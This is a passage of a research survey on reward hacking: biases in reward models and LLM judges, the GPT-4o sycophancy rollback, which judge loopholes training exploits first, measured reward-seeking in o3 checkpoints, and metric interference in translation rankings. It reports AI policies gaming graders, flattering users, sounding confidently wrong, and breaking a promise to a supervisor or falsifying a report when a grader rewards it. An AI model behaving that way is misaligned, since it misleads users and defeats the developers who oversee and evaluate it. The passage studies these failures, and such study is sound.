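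More careful testing on a fixed set of answers doesn't solve this. Lamparth and colleagues consider a developer who edits a reward model to remove one bias. The edit may work, shift the policy onto a different bias, or overcorrect and lower true reward. They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcomes differ only in what the optimised policy writes, so the developer has to optimise a policy and examine its answers. They also surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none published with the evidence needed to show that the policy hadn't just shifted to a different bias.

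### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers use the KL penalty to limit this kind of damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. Financial returns are a standard example.

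Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and that the very high scores are all errors. One answer in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A new policy gives such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is roughly

$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

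True quality hardly changes, since 99.9% of the answers are the same as before. Using still rarer answers requires even less KL divergence. A policy that gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average score by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They call it catastrophic Goodhart when a policy gets an enormous proxy reward but no more true reward than the policy it started from.

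This trick is inefficient when the score is light-tailed. If the probability of a score above t falls like e⁻ᵗ, gaining 10 points in the same way requires nearly 10 nats of KL divergence when t is large.

The KL penalty can work well when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's probability by one factor for its true reward and another for its error. If the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change the balance between good and bad answers, so the first shifts probability towards good ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens, assuming there is no limit to how good an answer can be.

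To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original policy to gain about 0.02 points. These reward models were therefore probably light-tailed, although testing two models with one search method doesn't show that others are, and a more powerful search might find larger errors.

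Light-tailed errors do not by themselves explain the fall in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on true quality. An example adapted from theirs shows that even a little dependence can make true reward fall. Let true reward follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling answers, whose true reward is within 1 point of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. If we keep only the answers that score at least 1 point above average, their mean true reward is 0.74 above average. Raising the cutoff to 3 points lowers that mean to 0.34, because only one answer in 740 is really that good, whereas about 7% of middling answers score that high by luck.

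That is a real decline in true quality, and it happens without extreme errors or bias. True quality falls *below* its starting level only if the overrated answers are worse than the policy's usual ones. Features that raise the score while making answers worse cause this.

### Shortcuts learned from human choices

Reward models pick up such features from their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a preference dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer used lists or similar formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its loss by learning these tendencies, even if people didn't choose the answers for their formatting or jargon.

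Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated each feature by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more heavily formatted, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the dataset scored the same pairs. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on about 39% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

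Formatting was the exception. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too. The reward models therefore predict human choices about formatting fairly well, and any error comes mostly from people choosing formatting that doesn't serve them. The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did overall, but they often disagreed with people about individual pairs.

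More recent measurements show that some of these biases have reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that came top of RewardBench 2. For each school maths problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about the same length, and with a version of the correct answer padded to nearly 480 words. An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did little better than guessing when the lengths matched, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

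Reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound confident. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher, although a hedged mistake is less likely to mislead anyone. A policy trained on such scores learns to sound certain whether or not it is right.

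Fein and colleagues measured agreement with the user only on questions where a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer. They then added the user's suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the reward model favoured the answer that agreed with that suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
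| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The first column should be zero, since each model identified the right answer when the user gave no opinion. Even the benchmark leader changed its ranking on nearly a third of these questions. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal state. They found no direction whose removal reduced the agreement bias without also making the model less likely to agree with users who were right.

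These features tend to occur together, so suppressing one can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the leading Skywork reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and each answer's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have missed both problems. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels over the four repetitions of the experiment, so the penalty was responsible.

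### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

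OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

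OpenAI released the sycophantic model despite testing it first. The evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

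Part of the problem was that the trial measured success partly by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had used as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the trial. Even a scorer that predicted those ratings perfectly would have had the same flaw, because approval of a single answer was the wrong target. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects, so the rating signal is a likely but unproven cause.

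### Which flaw comes first?

An evaluator may have dozens of flaws, but a policy in training usually exploits only a few of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) showed that a simple calculation can predict which flaw the policy exploits first. The evaluators were LLM judges that accept or reject a maths answer by comparing it with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, and the paper studied 14 known patterns of such answers.

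Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore defined a pattern's *exposure* as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of such answers that it wrongly accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

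They tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges, recording every exposure before training began. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6, and the pattern the starting policy produced most often came first in only 2. Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation began, with each doubling roughly halving the number of steps it took.

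A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary test answers rarely contain such patterns, so the weakness barely affected accuracy.

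Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so an undeserved reward counts for more when most of the other answers fail. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems, compared with nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem. A developer who trains on hard problems to get the most out of each answer also reinforces exploits most strongly.

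The prediction covers only the first flaw the policy exploits. Once one pattern fills most of the output, another that the judge accepts even more often can displace it. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the leading pattern in two runs, the policy exploited a different one, 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had appeared without the rule.

The study used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 training steps. The untouched policy almost never produced the patterns (19 times in nearly 175,000 answers), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples for the main runs. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in at most 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler predictors disagreed. Exposure predicted the result correctly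 in all six. This supports the formula, but it doesn't show how often policies exploit judges when nobody has planted patterns.

The study also did not test reward models that return a score. The same reasoning should still apply to them, with the amount of overrating in place of the false-positive rate. It would explain why length, formatting and confident phrasing are such common problems, since every policy already varies in these features and even slight overrating adds reward at every step. The high-scoring strings that Kwa and colleagues found by searching are so improbable that a policy would almost certainly never produce one by chance.

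### Policies that follow their grader

A policy doesn't need any idea of what its grader rewards, because training reinforces whatever scored well. But a more capable model may form beliefs about its grader and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) measures this tendency, which it calls *reward-seeking*, and includes reward models among the graders that a model might try to satisfy.

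Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that follows the grader then behaves like one that follows the developer. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty, and the second copy's documents reversed these roles. If the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction their graders reward, the model's beliefs about its grader must be influencing what it does.

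*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete a coding task. The paper reports how often each copy broke its promise.

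| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In matters of pure coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also more often followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents gave users and leaders conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

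Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original model.

The evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model wouldn't be strong evidence that it doesn't seek reward.

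If reward-seeking grows with training, predictions based on exposure become less reliable. Exposure depends on how often the starting policy produces a pattern. A reward-seeking policy could produce an answer because it predicts that the grader will accept it, even if it never gave that answer before training. An audit of the starting policy would miss such answers.

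## What happens when the same reward model selects the outputs and grades them?

A developer who has used a reward model to train a policy or pick its answers can't rely on the same model's score to show that the answers are better, because the training or selection was meant to raise that score.

The best evidence on how misleading such a score can be comes from machine translation, where researchers have collected human ratings on a large scale for years. The field's trained metrics closely resemble reward models. COMET, for example, is a network trained on human ratings to score a translation, given the source text and a human reference translation. Developers use these metrics both to build translation systems and to grade them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this double use *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

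### Direct and indirect interference

In an ordinary evaluation, a metric M scores the output h(x) that a system h produces for an input x. Under interference, some metric M′ has already shaped the output:

$$M(x,\,h(x)) \quad\text{becomes}\quad M(x,\,h(x;\,M'))$$

M′ can be M itself or a different metric that makes similar mistakes. Interference is *direct* when the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in best-of-n. It is *indirect* when the metric changes the system that writes them, for example by filtering its training data or supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

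Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) by its score is a mild case of indirect interference. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, but the reward model overrates some of them because of their stylistic habits, and this error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The top-scoring checkpoint will then appear about 0.19 points better than the average one. Scoring it again on held-out prompts protects against overfitting to particular prompts, but it won't remove this lead, because the same habits will turn up in the new answers and the same reward model will overrate them again.

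The usual remedy is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Whether that works depends on how much the two metrics' errors have in common. Let the selecting metric's score be the true quality X plus an error Z₁, and the second metric's score be X plus an error Z₂. If all three follow normal distributions and neither error depends on X, then on average

$$\text{gain on the second metric} = \text{true gain} \times \left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)$$

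In the earlier best-of-16 example, where the metric's error varies as much as true quality does, the score rises by 2.5 points and quality by 1.25. The score on a second metric with independent errors would rise by 1.25 on average, matching the gain in quality. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second score would rise by about 1.9.

Pombal and colleagues suspect that translation metrics do share mistakes, since most have similar architectures and learn from similar data.

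### Selecting translations with a metric

*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding samples many candidate translations and uses a metric to compare each one with all the others, as if the others were reference translations. It then outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to generate 20 candidate translations of each text in a standard test set. They selected translations by MBR, using each of several metrics in turn, and compared the results with *greedy decoding*, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step. COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics, while chrF counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. The table shows four average scores for English-to-Chinese translation (higher is better).

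| Selected by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Each metric used to select outputs gave its own selections the highest score. When COMET selected the outputs, its score rose by 1.16 points. Between systems that weren't optimized for any metric, a COMET gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell by 3.5 points, so at least one metric moved in the wrong direction.

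The disagreement came from about a third of the texts, where switching from greedy decoding to COMET selection moved COMET and chrF in opposite directions. The two metrics moved in the same direction on about 63%. When Pombal and colleagues instead improved the system by replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, without selecting outputs by a metric, COMET and chrF agreed on more than 70% of the texts. With COMET selection, COMET rose while chrF fell on many texts, and COMET tended to rise even where chrF didn't change.

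Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same way, though less strongly. COMET scored individual translations higher than their chrF scores would predict, but its average fell slightly, so a developer looking only at averages might miss the distortion. On the other three language pairs in the study, each metric's average rose when the other was used to select translations.

LLM judges were no better. Pombal and colleagues also selected Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to judge text, and with InstructScore, another LLM judge.

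| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting outputs with Prometheus raised their Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78. Each judge's scores also rose slightly when the other judge selected the outputs, while COMET and chrF scores fell.

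Filtering training data had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained four copies of Gemma-2B, a small open language model, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They drew one set at random and selected the other three using CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, one metric per set. Most metrics, including those that count matching words or characters, scored the filtered copies above the one trained on random examples, so filtering probably helped. But each of the three filtering metrics gave its highest score to the copy trained on the set it was used to select, so their scores can't show which filter was best.

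None of this proves that COMET is wrong rather than chrF, and only human ratings can show which is right. A good translation can lose chrF points by using different words from the reference, and chrF generally matches human judgments less closely than trained metrics do.

### What human raters found

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had already collected such ratings in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to select one, by MBR if the metric needs a reference and by best-of-n if it doesn't. For six language pairs, with 400 source texts each, human raters marked the errors in 11 to 15 translations of every text. Each translation got an error score from 0 (best) to 25.

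Selecting translations by a single metric greatly improved their scores on that metric. When MetricX, which counts errors, was used for selection, its average over 14 language pairs fell from 1.58 to 0.66. Human raters evaluated translations selected by each of eight single metrics and saw no general improvement over greedy decoding with any of them. In four cases, including the Chinese-to-English translations selected by MetricX, they found the selected translations significantly worse.

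Switching to a related metric would not have revealed the problem. People rated the translations selected by MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that works without a reference, as worse than those from greedy decoding, but the selected translations scored better on six other trained metrics. These included the standard MetricX and every version of xCOMET and CometKiwi that Kovacs and colleagues tried. COMET and BLEURT scores did decline. A developer who checked the selections with xCOMET would still have reported an improvement, even though xCOMET comes from a different research group.

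One error that the selecting metrics missed comes from a Chinese text in which someone phones a seller to ask whether an item has shipped. The seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and the largest version of xCOMET both selected an English version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It reads smoothly, and both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, which was accurate but slightly clumsy. The human rater gave the selected version 11 error points and the greedy one 1 point. CometKiwi and COMET scored the selected version below the greedy one.

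The same trade-off appeared in the averages for Chinese user reviews. When MetricX selected the translations, fluency errors fell from 0.51 points to 0.22, but accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR with metrics like MetricX encourages this trade-off because the metric compares candidates only with one another, without using the source. If the model often makes the same fluent mistake, the candidates that contain it raise each other's scores.

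Random noise alone can't explain these results, because it would have left some real gain. The metrics must have overrated translations that were worse in other respects, just as some reward models overrate confident wrong answers.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR with a single metric to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think the difference may come from better translation models. Their raters scored Gemini's greedy translations above the professional human references in all six language pairs, especially for fluency. Older systems produced more clumsy sentences for a metric to filter out. When a model already writes fluently, selection improves its output less, and the metric's errors can outweigh the benefit.

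Selecting by several metrics together did work. The best method used both trained metrics and ones that count matching words. It ranked all 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found its translations significantly better than the greedy ones. They were also better than those selected by single metrics, although they scored lower on MetricX than the translations selected by MetricX alone. A fluent mistranslation has to score well on most of the metrics to be chosen, so the method helps to the extent that the metrics' errors differ.

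Kovacs and colleagues used only one translation model, and a single rater scored all versions of each text. Using the same rater makes comparisons between versions fairer but doesn't remove the effect of individual taste.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Pombal and colleagues developed MINTADJUST, a correction for cases where a metric has already shaped the outputs. It replaces the metric's score with an estimate of what the score would have been without interference.

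MINTADJUST adjusts the COMET scores of translations that COMET itself selected. It uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. The random forest is trained on translations that no metric selected, then applied to the ones COMET selected. If translations with a certain combination of the four scores usually get 85 from COMET, and a selected translation with the same combination gets 88, MINTADJUST scores it at about 85. The method needs no human ratings.

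The test used a version of Tower-v2 entered in the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition, where systems translate new texts and people rate the results. This version used MBR with COMET, and it came first on all 11 language pairs in the automatic metrics but not in the human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues measured how well each evaluator compared Tower with its competitors, using *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, this compares how strongly the human ratings and the metric support the claim that one system is better. If p is the p-value of that claim, the pair counts as

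$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

If the human ratings give 0.05 and the metric gives 0.60, for example, the pair counts as 0.45.

| Evaluator | All competitors | Strong competitors only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (selected Tower's outputs) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

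The correction beat plain COMET by only 0.0001 over all competitors. The improvement was larger against the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) but still under 0.01. Other versions did better, and the best reached 0.866. It used only metrics that read a reference, and it learned from the outputs of all the other systems. But Pombal and colleagues tried many combinations on the same test data, so some of that improvement may be luck.

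Replacing COMET with any other single metric made the comparison slightly less accurate, even though COMET had chosen Tower's outputs. chrF, the metric least like COMET, was by far the least accurate. A second evaluator therefore needs to be accurate as well as independent. Selection by COMET also inflates the scores of related metrics, which the MINTADJUST correction uses as inputs. If all the metrics overrate the same fluent mistake, the corrected score will too.

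### The WMT25 rankings

The next year's WMT competition showed the problem on a larger scale, because the organisers published an automatic ranking before the human one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of five evaluators for most language pairs. These are three trained metrics (versions of xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi) and two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A) that used grading instructions called GEMBA. The resulting score, AutoRank, is 1 for the best system and highest for the worst. The organisers included LLM judges partly to offset any advantage for systems built with the trained metrics, but they warned that some entrants had used GEMBA as a reward too.

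Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on the Hunyuan language model, came first in AutoRank on every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, November 2025) reports less favourable results from the human evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in that evaluation and reached the top group on 14 of 16 language pairs. The table compares the two systems on seven language pairs with English as the source. Human scores run from 0 to 100. A range of ranks means that the ratings couldn't reliably separate the systems. The ranking also includes human translators.

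| Into | Shy: AutoRank | Shy: human score (rank) | Gemini: AutoRank | Gemini: human score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 (1–4) | 4.4 | 79.4 (1–4) |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 (2–4) | 4.0 | 83.8 (6–11) |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 (2) | 3.4 | 88.7 (1) |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 (5) | 1.8 | 77.6 (2) |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 (5–6) | 2.5 | 78.8 (2) |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 (8–12) | 2.5 | 85.8 (2–4) |
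| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 (11–16) | 5.8 | 60.6 (4) |

Shy's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, the largest version of xCOMET and an LLM judge that used the GEMBA instructions. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may explain its fall. Shy was not the best system, despite having the best metric scores, but it was still a strong one. People rated it best on ten language pairs among the smaller open systems, which competed in their own category.

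The separate scores behind AutoRank fit this explanation. AutoRank uses a smaller version of xCOMET than the one used to train Shy. On translations into Czech, it gave Shy 0.639 and Gemini 0.574. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored Gemini higher, at 91.5 to Shy's 89.4, and the human raters also preferred Gemini. xCOMET and GPT-4.1 disagreed on Estonian and Egyptian Arabic too, and the human raters agreed with GPT-4.1 both times. GPT-4.1 was not fully independent of Shy's training either, since it used the same grading instructions as Shy's second reward.

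Two results limit how much interference can explain. Most of Shy's collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably came from writing Modern Standard Arabic instead, as many systems did. A metric that isn't told which variety to expect can't penalise that. Human raters also gave several other specialised entries scores below 5. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, AutoRank used only a version of chrF, which the organisers don't list among Shy's rewards. AutoRank also placed Shy first there, but people ranked it sixth. A metric can therefore rank the wrong system first even when it played no part in producing the outputs.

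Other systems also ranked differently with human raters than in AutoRank. In2x, which used MBR, was second in AutoRank on English to Japanese but between 9th and 16th with human raters. Anthropic's Claude 4, which the organisers had simply prompted to translate, was 12th in AutoRank among the 18 systems that people rated on English to Russian, but between third and fifth in the human ranking. Selecting with metrics didn't always lead to a fall. Algharb used both MBR and a metric that works without a reference, and human raters put it first on English to Chinese, three places above its position in AutoRank. These finished systems differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of interference as a controlled experiment can.

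AutoRank also determined which entries received human ratings in 2025, so people might never have rated a system that the metrics underrated. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every submission except obviously broken ones, and that it would not release a preliminary automatic ranking.

Many developers are replacing trained metrics with LLM judges. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's developers say that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human ratings, and they grade their own translation model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But entrants have also begun to select their outputs with LLM judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations two at a time and submitted the one with the most votes. An automatic ranking by LLM judges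 could therefore favour systems like theirs, just as rankings by xCOMET could favour Shy. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents one such ranking of the 2026 entries, with Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 near the top. Without human ratings, nobody can tell from that ranking how much of a system's lead comes from better translations.

### From translation metrics to reward models

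The statistical argument applies to any evaluator that makes errors, including a chatbot's reward model. The size of the distortion in chat is harder to infer from the translation results. A translation has to follow its source, which limits how much it can vary, whereas two good answers to a request for advice may differ in length, structure, tone and content. A reward model for chat can therefore misjudge more features, so selecting the answers it scores highest can favor more kinds of error. Most of the translation metrics also used a human reference, at least during evaluation, while a chatbot's reward model usually has only the prompt and the answer.

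A chatbot may, however, have more room for real improvement than Gemini had in translation. In AlpacaFarm, where the starting model was much weaker, the share of answers that people preferred rose under moderate best-of-n selection. A higher score after selection can therefore come with a large real gain, a small one or none. The translation results suggest that the real gain shrinks as the starting model gets better, because a better model produces fewer bad answers to weed out.

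These effects appeared after little optimisation. By the best-of-n formula, choosing one of 20 candidates moves the output by at most 2 nats, and choosing one of 128 by at most 3.9. Reinforcement learning often goes much further. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to do more harm than indirect, and their comparison supports this, but the only indirect form they tested was data filtering. Using the metric as a reward is also indirect, and it can change a policy far more than choosing among 20 candidates. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that policies trained on human preferences might suffer less because such training doesn't use the evaluating metric directly, but this reason no longer holds when a developer grades the policy with the reward model that trained it.

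Switching to a second reward model is likely to have the same problem as switching from MetricX to xCOMET, because many open reward models are trained on the same few preference datasets. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to confident mistakes than to hesitant ones. If a developer used one of them to train a policy and another to grade it, both scores would rise as the policy learned to sound more certain.

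Little is known about how much the scores would rise, or how much of that rise people would confirm. Pombal and colleagues wanted to study interference from preference training, as well as interference on tasks other than translation, but found too few human ratings to do so.

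## Does a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, solve the problem?

A developer who can't trust a second reward model could use an LLM judge that reasons before it scores, or a panel of judges from different companies. There are good reasons to expect both to help.

Judges that reason usually do better on static tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B pick the better of two answers. It agreed with a much larger model 79.8% of the time when it answered at once and 85.0% when it reasoned first. After fine-tuning, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. Stronger judges also have smaller biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the two answers on a deliberately tricky benchmark. The swap reversed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts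 and 12% to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts.

A stronger judge also helps during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On the medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

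The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges, that rises to 90%. Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets (cited in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

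### Training against judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested whether the advantage on static tests would persist under optimisation. They used the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score about 164,000 answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, which makes them close to ordinary reward models. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

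The policies were three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Liu and colleagues trained them with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using one judge per run. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

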